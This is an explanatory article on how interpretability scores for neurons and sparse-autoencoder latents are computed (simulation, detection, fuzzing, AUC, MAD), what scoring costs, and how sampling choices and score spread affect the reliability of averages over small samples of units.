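# How reliable are average interpretability scores computed from a small sample of neurons?

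## How neurons are explained and scored, and why only a few are

A neural network consists of many small components called neurons, each of which turns its input into a number, its activation. Some neurons in an image classifier activate strongly on photographs of dogs and stay near zero on everything else, and some in a language model do the same for a certain kind of word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what individual neurons respond to and describe it in a short text, called an explanation. Explanations can be wrong, vague or too narrow, so researchers also test each one against the neuron's activations and express the result as a number, the interpretability score.

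Large models have too many components for anyone to read every score, so papers publish averages, often over 50 or 100 neurons out of thousands or more. How reliable such an average is depends partly on statistics, but also on what a single score measures and how researchers obtain it.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields one number per input. In practice, a unit is usually a neuron, a channel of a vision model (a filter applied across the whole image) or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small extra network trained to represent a model's activations using only a few directions from a large set. Each of its outputs is called a latent, or a "feature" in many papers. Researchers turned to latents because most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe in a sentence.

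### From activations to an explanation

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) divides the usual procedure into explanation, scoring and aggregation, and names two systems that dominate practice. OpenAI introduced the first in 2023, when it used GPT-4 to explain and score all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller language model. The second comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

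Paulo and colleagues first ran a language model over 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and recorded where each SAE latent was active. For each latent, they gave another language model, the explainer, 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and asked it to describe what the snippets had in common. They then gave the explanation and other snippets to a scorer, also a language model, which had to predict from the explanation alone where the latent would be active. People can also act as explainer or scorer. Many pipelines show the explainer only the inputs with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that the resulting explanations are more concise but miss much of what activates the latent more weakly.

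One of their latents, number 3031 at layer 5, was strongly active in a sentence that begins "I spoke with her, and she had this awesome opportunity". The explainer described the latent as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". With that description, the scorer reached 0.95 on a test called detection and 0.88 on one called fuzzing, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5. A layer-0 latent active in the same sentence had an explanation that starts "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers nearly any noun, and it scored only 0.68 and 0.56.

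### Scores for text: simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI's original test, simulation, is the most demanding. From the explanation, the scorer predicts how active the unit will be at every token of a text. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations and the predicted ones:

$$
r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}
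$$

Here *aₜ* is the real activation at token *t*, *âₜ* is the predicted activation, and a bar marks an average over all tokens. Chen (2026) explains in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that OpenAI's code pools the tokens from all of a unit's test texts into one such sum.

Take six tokens from the sentence above. The activations and predictions in this table are invented.

| Token | Real activation | Prediction from "feminine pronouns" | Prediction from "people and talking" |
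|---|---|---|---|
| spoke | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| with | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| her | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| , | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| she | 4 | 9 | 6 |

The real activations average 2 and the first set of predictions averages 3. The products of their deviations from these averages at each token sum to 72, and the squared deviations sum to 56 for the real activations and 108 for the predictions. The score is therefore 72 divided by the square root of 56 × 108, or 0.93. It is below 1 because the scorer predicted the same activation for "she" as for "her". With the vaguer explanation, the scorer also predicts activity on "spoke", and the correlation drops to 36 divided by the square root of 56 × 54, or about 0.65. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so the first score would still be 0.93 if the 9s were 1s.

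Detection drops the token-by-token prediction. The scorer reads whole snippets and answers, for each, whether the unit is active anywhere in it. In EleutherAI's 2024 version the test for one latent used 50 activating snippets, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random snippets on which the latent was silent. Since the two groups differ in size, EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate in each group:

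$$
\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating snippets accepted}}{\text{all activating snippets}} + \frac{\text{other snippets rejected}}{\text{all other snippets}}\right)
$$

A scorer that accepts 45 of the 50 snippets and rejects 16 of the 20 gets the average of 0.90 and 0.80, which is 0.85. A scorer that accepts everything gets 0.5, even though it is right on 50 of the 70 snippets.

Fuzzing returns to testing individual tokens. The scorer sees snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For latent 3031, it should answer yes if "her" is marked and no if "spoke" is marked. Pipelines differ in where they place the incorrect marks. EleutherAI's 2024 version put them on inactive tokens in activating snippets, while the fuzzing runs that Chen examined on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units, put them in snippets where the latent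 is not active.

These tests measure related but different things. An explanation that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues computed several scores on the same 800 explanations and found that fuzzing tracks simulation most closely. They also had people rate 81 explanations. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so all three scores partly predict human judgments of an explanation's quality but can't replace them.

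### Scores for vision models: AUC and mean activation difference

Explanations of neurons in vision models can be scored without a language model. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses the explanation as a prompt for a text-to-image generator, then runs the vision model on the generated images and on a control set of ordinary photographs. The score compares the neuron's activations on the two sets. If the explanation is right, the generated images should activate the neuron more than the controls do.

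Write *A* with index 0 for the *n* activations on control images and *A* with index 1 for the *m* activations on generated images. The first CoSy score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which amounts to the share of all control–generated pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation:

$$
\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n\,m}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b]
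$$

The second is the mean activation difference, or MAD, the gap between the two average activations in units of the spread among the controls:

$$
\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b-\bar a}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{a\in A_0}(a-\bar a)^2}}
$$

Suppose a neuron's activations are 1, 2 and 3 on three control images and 2.5 and 4 on two generated ones. The generated image has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The average activation is 2 for the controls and 3.25 for the generated images, and the controls have a standard deviation of 1, so the MAD is (3.25 − 2) / 1 = 1.25. An AUC lies between 0 and 1, and 0.5 is chance level. The MAD has no upper limit, and a single extreme activation can change it a lot.

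Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each neuron stands for one class. In four models, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. AUC therefore separates correct labels from random ones, but that is an easy test. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng set two harder tests, in which a sound score should fall when half of a concept's labels are randomly deleted and when surplus labels are added. AUC and MAD each failed at least one of these tests, so a high value does not rule out an explanation that is too narrow or too broad.

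Some work on language models also uses AUC, but under other names. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compute detection and fuzzing scores as AUCs in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) scores detection with F1, which combines the share of active snippets found with the share of positive answers that were correct. A "detection score of 0.80" can therefore be any of three quantities, so averages from different papers may not be on the same scale even when the column headings match.

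### What it costs to score a unit

Human judgement is the expensive way to score a neuron's explanation. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and people's answers about whether the explained concept appears in each image. An exact value requires an answer for every image in the test collection, which was the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Online workers received 6 cents for a page of 15 images, or 0.4 cents per image. With three workers per image, scoring one explanation of one neuron would cost about 600 dollars.

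The same paper greatly reduces this cost. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample of images will probably contain none that show the concept. The paper's method favors images on which the neuron was very active and an automatic classifier detected the concept, then reweights the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. A second step combines the workers' answers with an estimate of how often workers err. With 90 images and two workers per image, evaluating an explanation cost 72 cents. Testing five explanation methods on 100 random neurons from each of two models still required evaluating 1,000 explanations, for a total of $720.

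Language-model scorers are cheaper, but by how much depends on the test. Simulation calls for a prediction at every token, detection for one short answer per snippet. At prices of July 2024, EleutherAI put simulation of a million latents at 96,000 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model, and detection or fuzzing at 2,540 dollars. Those figures cover only five test snippets per latent. EleutherAI also estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for 1,300 dollars with the open model Llama 3.1, or 8,500 dollars with Claude, against some 200,000 dollars by earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues later priced a more serious test of 100 snippets per latent. Divided down to a single explanation, and set beside the human ratings, the scoring prices look like this:

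| Scoring method | Test inputs | Dollars per explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people per image | 50,000 images | 600 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| Two people per image, selected images | 90 images | 0.72 | Oikarinen and colleagues |
| Simulation, one token at a time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 snippets | 2.19 | Paulo and colleagues |
| Simulation, all tokens at once, Llama 70B | 100 snippets | 0.036 | Paulo and colleagues |
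| Detection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 snippets | 0.055 | Paulo and colleagues |
| Detection, Llama 70B | 100 snippets | 0.006 | Paulo and colleagues |

The form of simulation that uses less compute requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens in its own prompt, and providers of leading closed models do not release those probabilities.

Actual studies report costs in the same range. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about 50 dollars on 540 latents, with 5 going to writing explanations and 45 to scoring them by detection and fuzzing. At that rate, 10,000 latents would cost a little over 900 dollars. Writing explanations without scoring them is cheaper. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) puts the cost of describing an entire set of GPT-2 latents at about 65 dollars with a small commercial model, or 1,088 dollars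 with a larger model from the same family.

Cost alone therefore no longer explains why a study would automatically score a sample of only 50. Some studies score nearly everything. The radiology study, for example, explained and scored 16,299 of its autoencoder's 16,384 latents. Others use small samples even when larger ones would cost little. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) compares two explanation methods on 26 latents, although it estimates that the more expensive one could explain a thousand for about $6.

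Benchmarks probably score few neurons partly because the work multiplies across methods, models and settings. CoSy's main comparison covers three methods on six models, so scoring 50 neurons per model requires 900 explanations and, at 50 generated images per explanation, about 45,000 images. Some explainers are also slow and expensive to run. MAIA, a language-model agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron, cost Oikarinen and colleagues about $65 for 100 neurons of one model and $116 for 100 of another, before any scoring. When people do the scoring, human effort still limits how many neurons can be covered.

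### A typical table entry

Whatever the reason for the small sample, the result reaches the reader in a compressed form. Here is an invented example in the usual format:

| Method | AUC | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.62 ± 0.25 | 50 neurons |

The scored neurons might be drawn at random from one layer, from the whole network, or from only those that passed a filter. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, scores 100 random latents per method, but draws them only from latents that passed tests of how strongly and in how many contexts they activate. Its average describes only the latents that passed, and the rest could score quite differently.

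The ± value is the standard deviation across neurons in CoSy's tables, but the standard error of the average in the crowd-sourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues. For the same 50 scores, the standard error would be about a seventh as large as the standard deviation.

A second team repeating the study might draw 50 other neurons, test the same neurons on other images, or keep both the neurons and the images but use another image generator. Each of these changes could move the 0.62, and the entry doesn't show by how much.

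## Which units are sampled and what their average estimates

The 0.62 in that table entry is an average over 50 neurons, but readers want to know about the many neurons that nobody scored. They take the number as an estimate of a target average, the average over every unit in some population. If the population has *N* units and unit *i* would score *yᵢ*, the target average is

$$
\bar Y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i
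$$

A sample gives only the average score of the *n* units scored, written *ȳ*. A larger random sample tends to bring *ȳ* closer to the average of the population it came from, but a sample from one layer, however large, doesn't estimate the average for the whole network. Researchers therefore have to define the population before they can judge how accurate the estimate is, and even a single layer contains more than one possible population.

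### One layer, three averages

Take an invented layer of ten SAE latents, scored by detection, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Latent | Active tokens per 10,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 (assigned) |
| B | 0 | 0.50 (assigned) |
| C | 1 | 0.95 |
| D | 1 | 0.90 |
| E | 2 | 0.90 |
| F | 2 | 0.85 |
| G | 4 | 0.80 |
| H | 10 | 0.75 |
| I | 30 | 0.65 |
| J | 50 | 0.60 |

Latents A and B never activate. Researchers call such latents dead, and many SAEs have some. Detection needs activating snippets, so it can't score a dead latent, and averaging over all ten latents requires assigning A and B a value. Here both get 0.5, because no explanation of a dead latent can do better than guessing.

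The average over all ten latents is 0.74. Over the eight that activate, it is 0.80. The third option is to weight each score by *fᵢ*, the latent's number of active tokens:

$$
\bar Y_f = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,y_i}{\sum_i f_i} = \frac{65.55}{100} \approx 0.66
$$

All three averages are correct, but they serve different purposes. The 0.74 average measures the SAE as a whole, including wasted latents. Someone who picks a working latent at random and reads its explanation can expect a score of 0.80. The weighted average suits someone who follows a model through a text and looks up whichever latents are active. These will mostly be I and J, which account for 80% of all activity. In a real model, the frequent latents might have better explanations, which would make the weighted average the highest of the three.

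Whether a latent counts as active also depends on how much text the researchers searched and what activation threshold they chose. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. A latent that activates at random about once per million tokens has a 27% chance of appearing in the smaller collection and is almost certain to appear in the larger one. Van der Ben and colleagues called a latent active if its highest activation exceeded 0.1 in Pythia-160M, a small language model, or 100 in the much larger Apertus-8B, whose activations are on a different scale. Describing a sample as "all active latents" is therefore incomplete without the corpus, its size and the threshold.

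### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every possible set of *n* units has the same chance of selection. The average from one sample can still be far off. Two latents drawn from the ten above might be A and B, with an average of 0.50, or C and D, with an average of 0.925. But the averages of all 45 possible pairs have a mean of 0.74, the target for the full layer. This makes the sample average an unbiased estimate, however the scores are distributed.

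This guarantee applies only to the list of neurons the researchers sampled from. Oikarinen and colleagues sampled their 100 neurons per model from one late layer in each of two image classifiers. That layer has 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50 and 3,072 in ViT-B-16. Their averages estimate how well each method explains the neurons in those two layers. The researchers note that some of the older methods might do better on lower layers, whose neurons respond to simpler things.

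Scores can differ a lot between layers. Kopf and colleagues drew their main samples from the second-to-last layer of each model, but also scored 50 random neurons in each of several layers of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Later layers generally scored higher. An average from the second-to-last layer therefore probably overestimates the average for a whole network of this kind.

Many studies take units in a convenient order instead of at random, and whether this biases the average depends on the order. Chen provides a rare direct check, with stored fuzzing scores for 500 random latents of a GPT-2 SAE and for the first 50 latents by index number. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the scorer, the average was 0.864 on the random latents and 0.841 on the first 50. With Llama 3.1 70B, the averages were 0.812 and 0.790. For each scorer, the two averages differ by about 0.02, as one would expect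 if the numbering of this SAE is arbitrary. Taking the first latents would be much riskier with a Matryoshka SAE, whose training pushes general concepts towards the low index numbers.

### Stratified samples

When researchers know in advance that scores differ between groups of units, they can sample each group, or stratum, separately. Layer is an obvious way to group units. Activation frequency is another, and it takes almost no extra work to measure because the pipeline must record activations before it can explain a unit.

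If stratum *h* contains *N* with index *h* of the *N* units, and its sampled units average *ȳ* with index *h*, the stratified estimate of the target average is

$$
\bar y_{\text{st}} = \sum_h W_h\,\bar y_h, \qquad W_h = \frac{N_h}{N}
$$

The weights matter whenever the sample sizes are not proportional to the sizes of the strata. The four main blocks of ResNet18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Suppose 25 channels are sampled from each block, and the blocks' average scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, respectively. The plain average of the 100 scores is 0.75, but the first block contains a fifteenth of the channels and the last contains more than half. Weighting each block's average by its number of channels gives an estimate of 0.83. Kopf and colleagues avoided the problem by plotting each layer separately.

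Stratification beats simple random sampling when the strata have different averages and each gets its proportional share of the sample. A simple random sample might happen to contain too many channels from the last block, and a proportional stratified sample can't. If *V* is the expected squared distance between estimate and target, and the strata are large compared with the samples, the gain is

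$$
V_{\text{random}} - V_{\text{proportional}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h\,(\bar Y_h-\bar Y)^2
$$

Stratification does not improve precision if all strata have the same average. In the ResNet18 example, if scores within each block have a standard deviation of 0.2, a proportional stratified sample of about 82 channels is as precise as a simple random sample of 100. This reduction in sample size is useful but modest, because most of the variation is between channels of the same block.

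Sampling equal numbers of channels from each block would do worse here than simple random sampling. It would take about 124 channels to match a simple random sample of 100, because a quarter of them would come from a block that barely affects the overall average. Equal numbers make sense for comparing the blocks with one another. For estimating the overall average, the best plan is to sample each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its scores, so more of the sample comes from large strata where scores vary widely.

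The activity-weighted average needs a different sampling plan, because a random sample of 50 latents out of thousands could easily miss the few that account for most activations. Researchers can give latents that activate often a higher chance of selection and correct for the unequal chances when averaging, much as Oikarinen and colleagues did with images when they showed raters mainly the informative ones.

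### Hand-picked samples

Researchers sometimes choose units for particular properties. Oikarinen and colleagues tested their rating procedure on five ResNet-50 neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", because they needed to know the correct answers to measure how often online workers were wrong. The error rate was 13%. Clear cases suited that purpose, although workers would probably make more mistakes on vaguer concepts. The average score of those five neurons would be almost useless as an estimate for neurons in general.

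A hand-picked sample can show that a kind of neuron exists, such as one with a precise and well-tested explanation, because a single example is enough. It can't show how common that kind is, even if more neurons are picked in the same way and scored.

A fixed selection rule is better than picking units by eye because other researchers can repeat it, but the result still applies only to units that satisfy the rule. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used several language-model agents to split a neuron's behavior into separate meanings and refine a description of each meaning. It analyzed the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three language models. This sample of 2,400 neurons is large, but it covers only the most frequently active ones. In the ten-latent example, the two most frequently active latents average 0.625, while the whole layer averages 0.74.

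The rule could also affect Liu and colleagues' finding of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the layer, in the model Llama-3.1-8B. A neuron that is active more often has more opportunities to respond to unrelated things, so the typical neuron may well have fewer meanings.

The average score also depends on which layers are sampled. After refinement, the simulation scores in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.508, 0.390, 0.516 and 0.411 in layers 5, 10, 20 and 31. The difference between layers 10 and 20 is about 0.13, more than twice the gain from refinement in any of the four layers. These layers were not randomly selected from the model's 32, so their overall average of 0.46 is not an estimate of the average for the whole model, even among its most active neurons.

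### Units that drop out for lack of data

A random sample can stop being random when some of its units cannot be scored. Van der Ben and colleagues, who studied how far pipeline choices shift scores, wanted about 250 active latents per model. They drew 300 at random from the full SAE for Pythia-160M and 2,000 for Apertus-8B, where far fewer latents reached the threshold. They then counted how many had enough activating examples in each of four corpora: the Pile (a large mixed collection of text), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub.

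| Model and requirement | The Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | Code | Any corpus | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, at least 1 example | 258 | 236 | 215 | 223 | 258 | 190 |
| Pythia, 10 examples | 143 | 134 | 131 | 133 | 143 | 121 |
| Apertus, at least 1 example | 244 | 244 | 234 | 221 | 264 | 189 |
| Apertus, 10 examples | 130 | 130 | 128 | 128 | 130 | 128 |

Only about one in eight of the latents sampled from Apertus-8B was active on the Pile. An average over those 244 could be accurate for active latents but still be a poor guide to the SAE as a whole, because most of its latents were inactive.

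The choice of corpus also affects which latents are sampled. In Pythia-160M, 258 latents had an example in the Pile, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia. Every latent that appeared in another corpus also appeared in the Pile, so a study that uses Wikipedia misses 43 latents that were active on the Pile. To compare corpora, van der Ben and colleagues kept only the latents active in all four, 190 for Pythia-160M, which excludes any that respond only to code or only to prose.

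Requiring ten activating examples, the number that pipelines often show the explainer, is stricter and removes many more latents. It cuts the Apertus latents from 264 to 130, a loss of 51%, and the Pythia-160M latents by 45%. Most of the removed latents are rare, and rare latents may score differently. In the ten-latent example, excluding latents with only one active token per 10,000 removes C and D, the two best explained, and lowers the average over active latents from 0.80 to 0.76.

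Van der Ben and colleagues call the effect of the corpus "a small selection bias". The counts can't confirm that it is small, because the bias also depends on scores that nobody has. One can, however, work out how bad it could be. If a share *c* of the population has scores, then

$$
\bar Y = c\,\bar Y_{\text{scored}} + (1-c)\,\bar Y_{\text{missing}}
$$

Suppose the scored latents average 0.70 and the unscored ones would average between 0.5 and 1. If 215 of 258 latents are scored, the average over all 258 lies between 0.67 and 0.75. If only half are scored, it lies between 0.60 and 0.85. These ranges leave out ordinary sampling uncertainty, and scoring more latents under the same rule would not narrow them. If a paper's claim covers only latents with ten activating examples, no scores are missing, but the average then supports no conclusion about the other latents.

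The radiology study, by contrast, scored nearly all of its latents, so even extreme scores for the rest would hardly change its average.

Units can also drop out of the sample when the explainer fails to describe them. When Oikarinen and colleagues ran the agent MAIA, it produced no description for about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and about 20 of the 100 ViT-B-16 neurons. They ran it again on those neurons instead of leaving them out. If the failures had been concentrated among neurons that are hard to describe, dropping them would have made MAIA look better than it was.

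### What recent studies sampled

*LINE*, a method for vision models, uses a language model to propose descriptions and an image generator to test them. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) averaged its scores over 100 neurons, deliberately concentrating on deeper layers, which they consider the most relevant to checking a model's safety. The table compares their sample with those of the other studies, some of which appear twice because they used different samples for different purposes.

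| Study | Units scored | How the units were chosen | What the conclusions are about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopf and colleagues, main comparison | 50 in each of six models | Random, second-to-last layer | Methods for explaining vision neurons |
| Oikarinen and colleagues, human ratings | 100 in each of two models | Random, one late layer | Methods for explaining vision neurons |
| Oikarinen and colleagues, one slow method | 984 of 2,048 and 422 of 3,072 | Not stated | The same |
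| Van der Ben and colleagues | About 250 in each of two models | Random from the full SAE, then active latents only | Reliability of scores for SAE latents |
| Chen, GPT-2 fuzzing scores | 500 | Random, one SAE | Flaws in public scoring data |
| Chen, Gemma fuzzing scores | 12 | All those with stored scores among the first 1,200 | The same |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 in each of 12 layers | Most frequently active, threshold not stated | Neurons of language models |
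| Zaigrajew and colleagues | 100 for each of six model–dataset pairs | From a late layer, chosen on purpose | Neurons of vision models |

The slow method in the third row is Clustered Compositional Explanations, which describes different ranges of a neuron's activation separately. Oikarinen and colleagues ran it on fewer neurons because it takes so long. They say that the subset used for MAIA was random, but for this method they give only the subset's size. The neurons might have been chosen at random or might be the first ones the program processed. Although the sample covers nearly half of a layer, its average could still be biased if the processing order was related to the scores.

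Similarly, the average for the 12 Gemma latents may not represent Gemma latents in general. Only these 12 of the 1,200 latents Chen checked had stored scores, and if people requested those scores because the latents looked interesting, the average describes latents that look interesting. Chen acknowledges that this part of the study uses little data.

Random selection is common in the table, but mostly within a single layer or SAE. The broader conclusions in the last column therefore depend on the assumption that other layers behave similarly, which Kopf and colleagues' results contradict for ResNet18. Even scoring every unit in a layer wouldn't show whether the result holds for other layers or for another trained model.

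Two averages can also differ when both samples come from the same population. Kopf and colleagues and Zaigrajew and colleagues both tested CLIP-Dissect, a method that matches a neuron's images to words, on the same layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average AUC was 0.95 over 50 neurons in the earlier study and 0.87 over 100 in the later one. Differences in how the two teams ran the method or the scoring could explain the gap, and so could chance in which neurons were sampled. How large a gap chance could produce depends on how much scores vary between neurons.

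## How widely scores differ from unit to unit

The more scores differ from neuron to neuron, the more chance can move an average over 50 of them. Researchers usually measure this variation by the standard deviation across units, which is roughly how far a typical unit's score lies from the average. For scores with a maximum of 1, published standard deviations range from under 0.1 to over 0.4. They depend on the score used, the explanation method, the test data and the kind of unit. Very different sets of scores can also have the same standard deviation.

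### OpenAI's scores for every neuron of GPT-2 XL

The best-known full set of scores, released by OpenAI in 2023, covers the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the explanation accounts for most of what activates the neuron strongly. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting".

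Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that neurons in layer 10 had an average score of 0.147 in the original paper, and that a score of 0.718 was better than roughly 98.5% of neurons. If that percentage holds within layer 10, the other 98.5% would have to average 0.134 even if the top 1.5% all had perfect scores. The best neurons therefore barely affect the average, which describes the poorly explained majority.

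A small random sample will usually miss the best neurons altogether. If exactly 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons score at least 0.8, the probability that a random sample of 50 contains none of them is

$$
\left(1-\frac{1000}{307200}\right)^{50} \approx 0.85
$$

About 85% of random 50-neuron samples from GPT-2 XL would include no neuron whose explanation scores at least 0.8. A sample would need about 920 neurons to have a 95% chance of including one. Missing such a neuron hardly affects the average, since replacing a neuron that scores 0.15 with one that scores 0.8 raises the average of 50 by only 0.013. So 50 neurons might be enough to show that explanations in this model are mostly poor, but they are far too few to show whether good ones exist.

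These scores also depend on the test text. Many neurons are rarely active, so random text may contain little activity for an explanation to predict. The original researchers therefore also tested explanations on a mix of random excerpts and the excerpts that activated the neuron most. Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores on this mix as more encouraging, although scores still tended to fall in deeper layers.

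*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) scored every neuron in much smaller language models, which had about 3 million parameters and were trained on simple children's stories. Some were modified so that only the most relevant neurons and attention units could stay active during part of each training step, which was meant to make these units more specialized. With GPT-4o mini as explainer and scorer, the average simulation score was 0.46 in one modified model and 0.41 in the ordinary one. The paper's plot shows the whole distribution shifting towards higher scores, so the gain doesn't come from just a few neurons.

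Both averages are far above the 0.147 for layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. This fits the original finding, which Atkinson and Feucht summarize, that scores fall steeply as the explained model gets larger. But the explainers, scorers and texts also differed, so model size may account for only part of the difference.

### CoSy's benchmark of vision neurons

In their 2024 benchmark, Kopf and colleagues compared three explanation methods and published standard deviations for each combination of model and method. MILAN generates free-form descriptions of the images that activate a neuron, CLIP-Dissect selects from a large list of words, and INVERT selects from the dataset's labels. The table shows their full results for 50 neurons per model, with the standard deviation after each ± sign.

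| Dataset and model | Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | MILAN | 0.61 ± 0.23 | 0.69 ± 1.35 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 3.85 ± 1.88 |
| | INVERT | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 3.23 ± 1.72 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | MILAN | 0.44 ± 0.23 | −0.08 ± 0.72 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.95 ± 0.08 | 4.98 ± 2.57 |
| | INVERT | 0.96 ± 0.06 | 4.62 ± 2.26 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | MILAN | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.12 ± 0.76 |
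| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.78 ± 0.19 | 1.29 ± 1.01 |
| | INVERT | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 1.67 ± 0.82 |
| ImageNet, DINO ViT-S/8 | MILAN | 0.59 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.91 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.95 ± 0.08 | 4.59 ± 2.62 |
| | INVERT | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 2.70 ± 3.48 |
| Places365, DenseNet161 | MILAN | 0.56 ± 0.28 | 0.44 ± 1.30 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.82 ± 0.21 | 2.52 ± 2.33 |
| | INVERT | 0.85 ± 0.16 | 2.21 ± 1.95 |
| Places365, ResNet50 | MILAN | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 1.11 ± 1.67 |
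| | CLIP-Dissect | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 3.73 ± 2.39 |
| | INVERT | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 3.54 ± 1.99 |

In the AUC column, high averages go with small standard deviations. Where the average is at least 0.92, the standard deviation lies between 0.06 and 0.11. Everywhere else it lies between 0.16 and 0.28. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. An AUC can't exceed 1, so if the average is close to 1, most scores have to be close to it too. For any score between 0 and 1 with average *m*, the standard deviation in the whole population is at most

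$$
\sigma_{\max}=\sqrt{m(1-m)}
$$

For scores between 0 and 1, the standard deviation can be at most 0.50 when the average is 0.5, but only about 0.20 when the average is 0.96. Methods that explain neurons better will therefore tend to have a smaller spread, so a researcher planning a study of a weak method shouldn't use the standard deviation from a strong one.

The spread also depends on the method used to explain the neurons. In the DINO model, a vision transformer trained without labels, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.08 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.27 for INVERT. This is probably because nearly all of CLIP-Dissect's explanations work well, while INVERT's work well for some neurons and badly for others.

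For MILAN, a wide spread in scores may be little evidence of which neurons are easy to explain. When Kopf and colleagues gave output neurons random labels, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23 across neurons, close to that for MILAN's explanations. An unrelated image can happen to activate a neuron more or less than the controls do, so the scores of wrong explanations vary widely around 0.5. Some of MILAN's descriptions were "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which are hard for an image generator to turn into a useful test.

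Results in the MAD column can differ even when the AUCs are the same. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT have identical AUC results on ResNet18, but their average MADs are 3.85 and 3.23. The AUC reaches its maximum of 1 once every generated image activates a neuron more than every control image, while the MAD still rises if the generated images activate the neuron even more strongly. However, a few neurons can have a large effect on the average MAD. INVERT's MAD on DINO has an average of 2.70 and a standard deviation of 3.48, which suggests that a minority of neurons have very high scores.

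### What the average and standard deviation leave out

The AUCs summarized as "0.93 ± 0.11" must have a skewed distribution, with many neurons bunched near the maximum of 1 and a tail of lower scores. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put about a quarter of the neurons above 1, which is impossible.

How long the tail is makes a practical difference. Here are two invented samples of 50 neurons that would both appear in a table as 0.93 ± 0.11:

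| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 44 neurons at 0.97, 6 at 0.63 | 49 neurons at 0.945, 1 at 0.17 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Median | 0.97 | 0.945 |
| Tenth percentile | 0.63 | 0.945 |
| Share below 0.7 | 12% | 2% |

In the first sample, one explanation in eight is weak, while in the second, all but one are good and the exception is worse than guessing. Someone who wants to rely on individual explanations would treat these two methods differently, but couldn't distinguish them by their averages and standard deviations.

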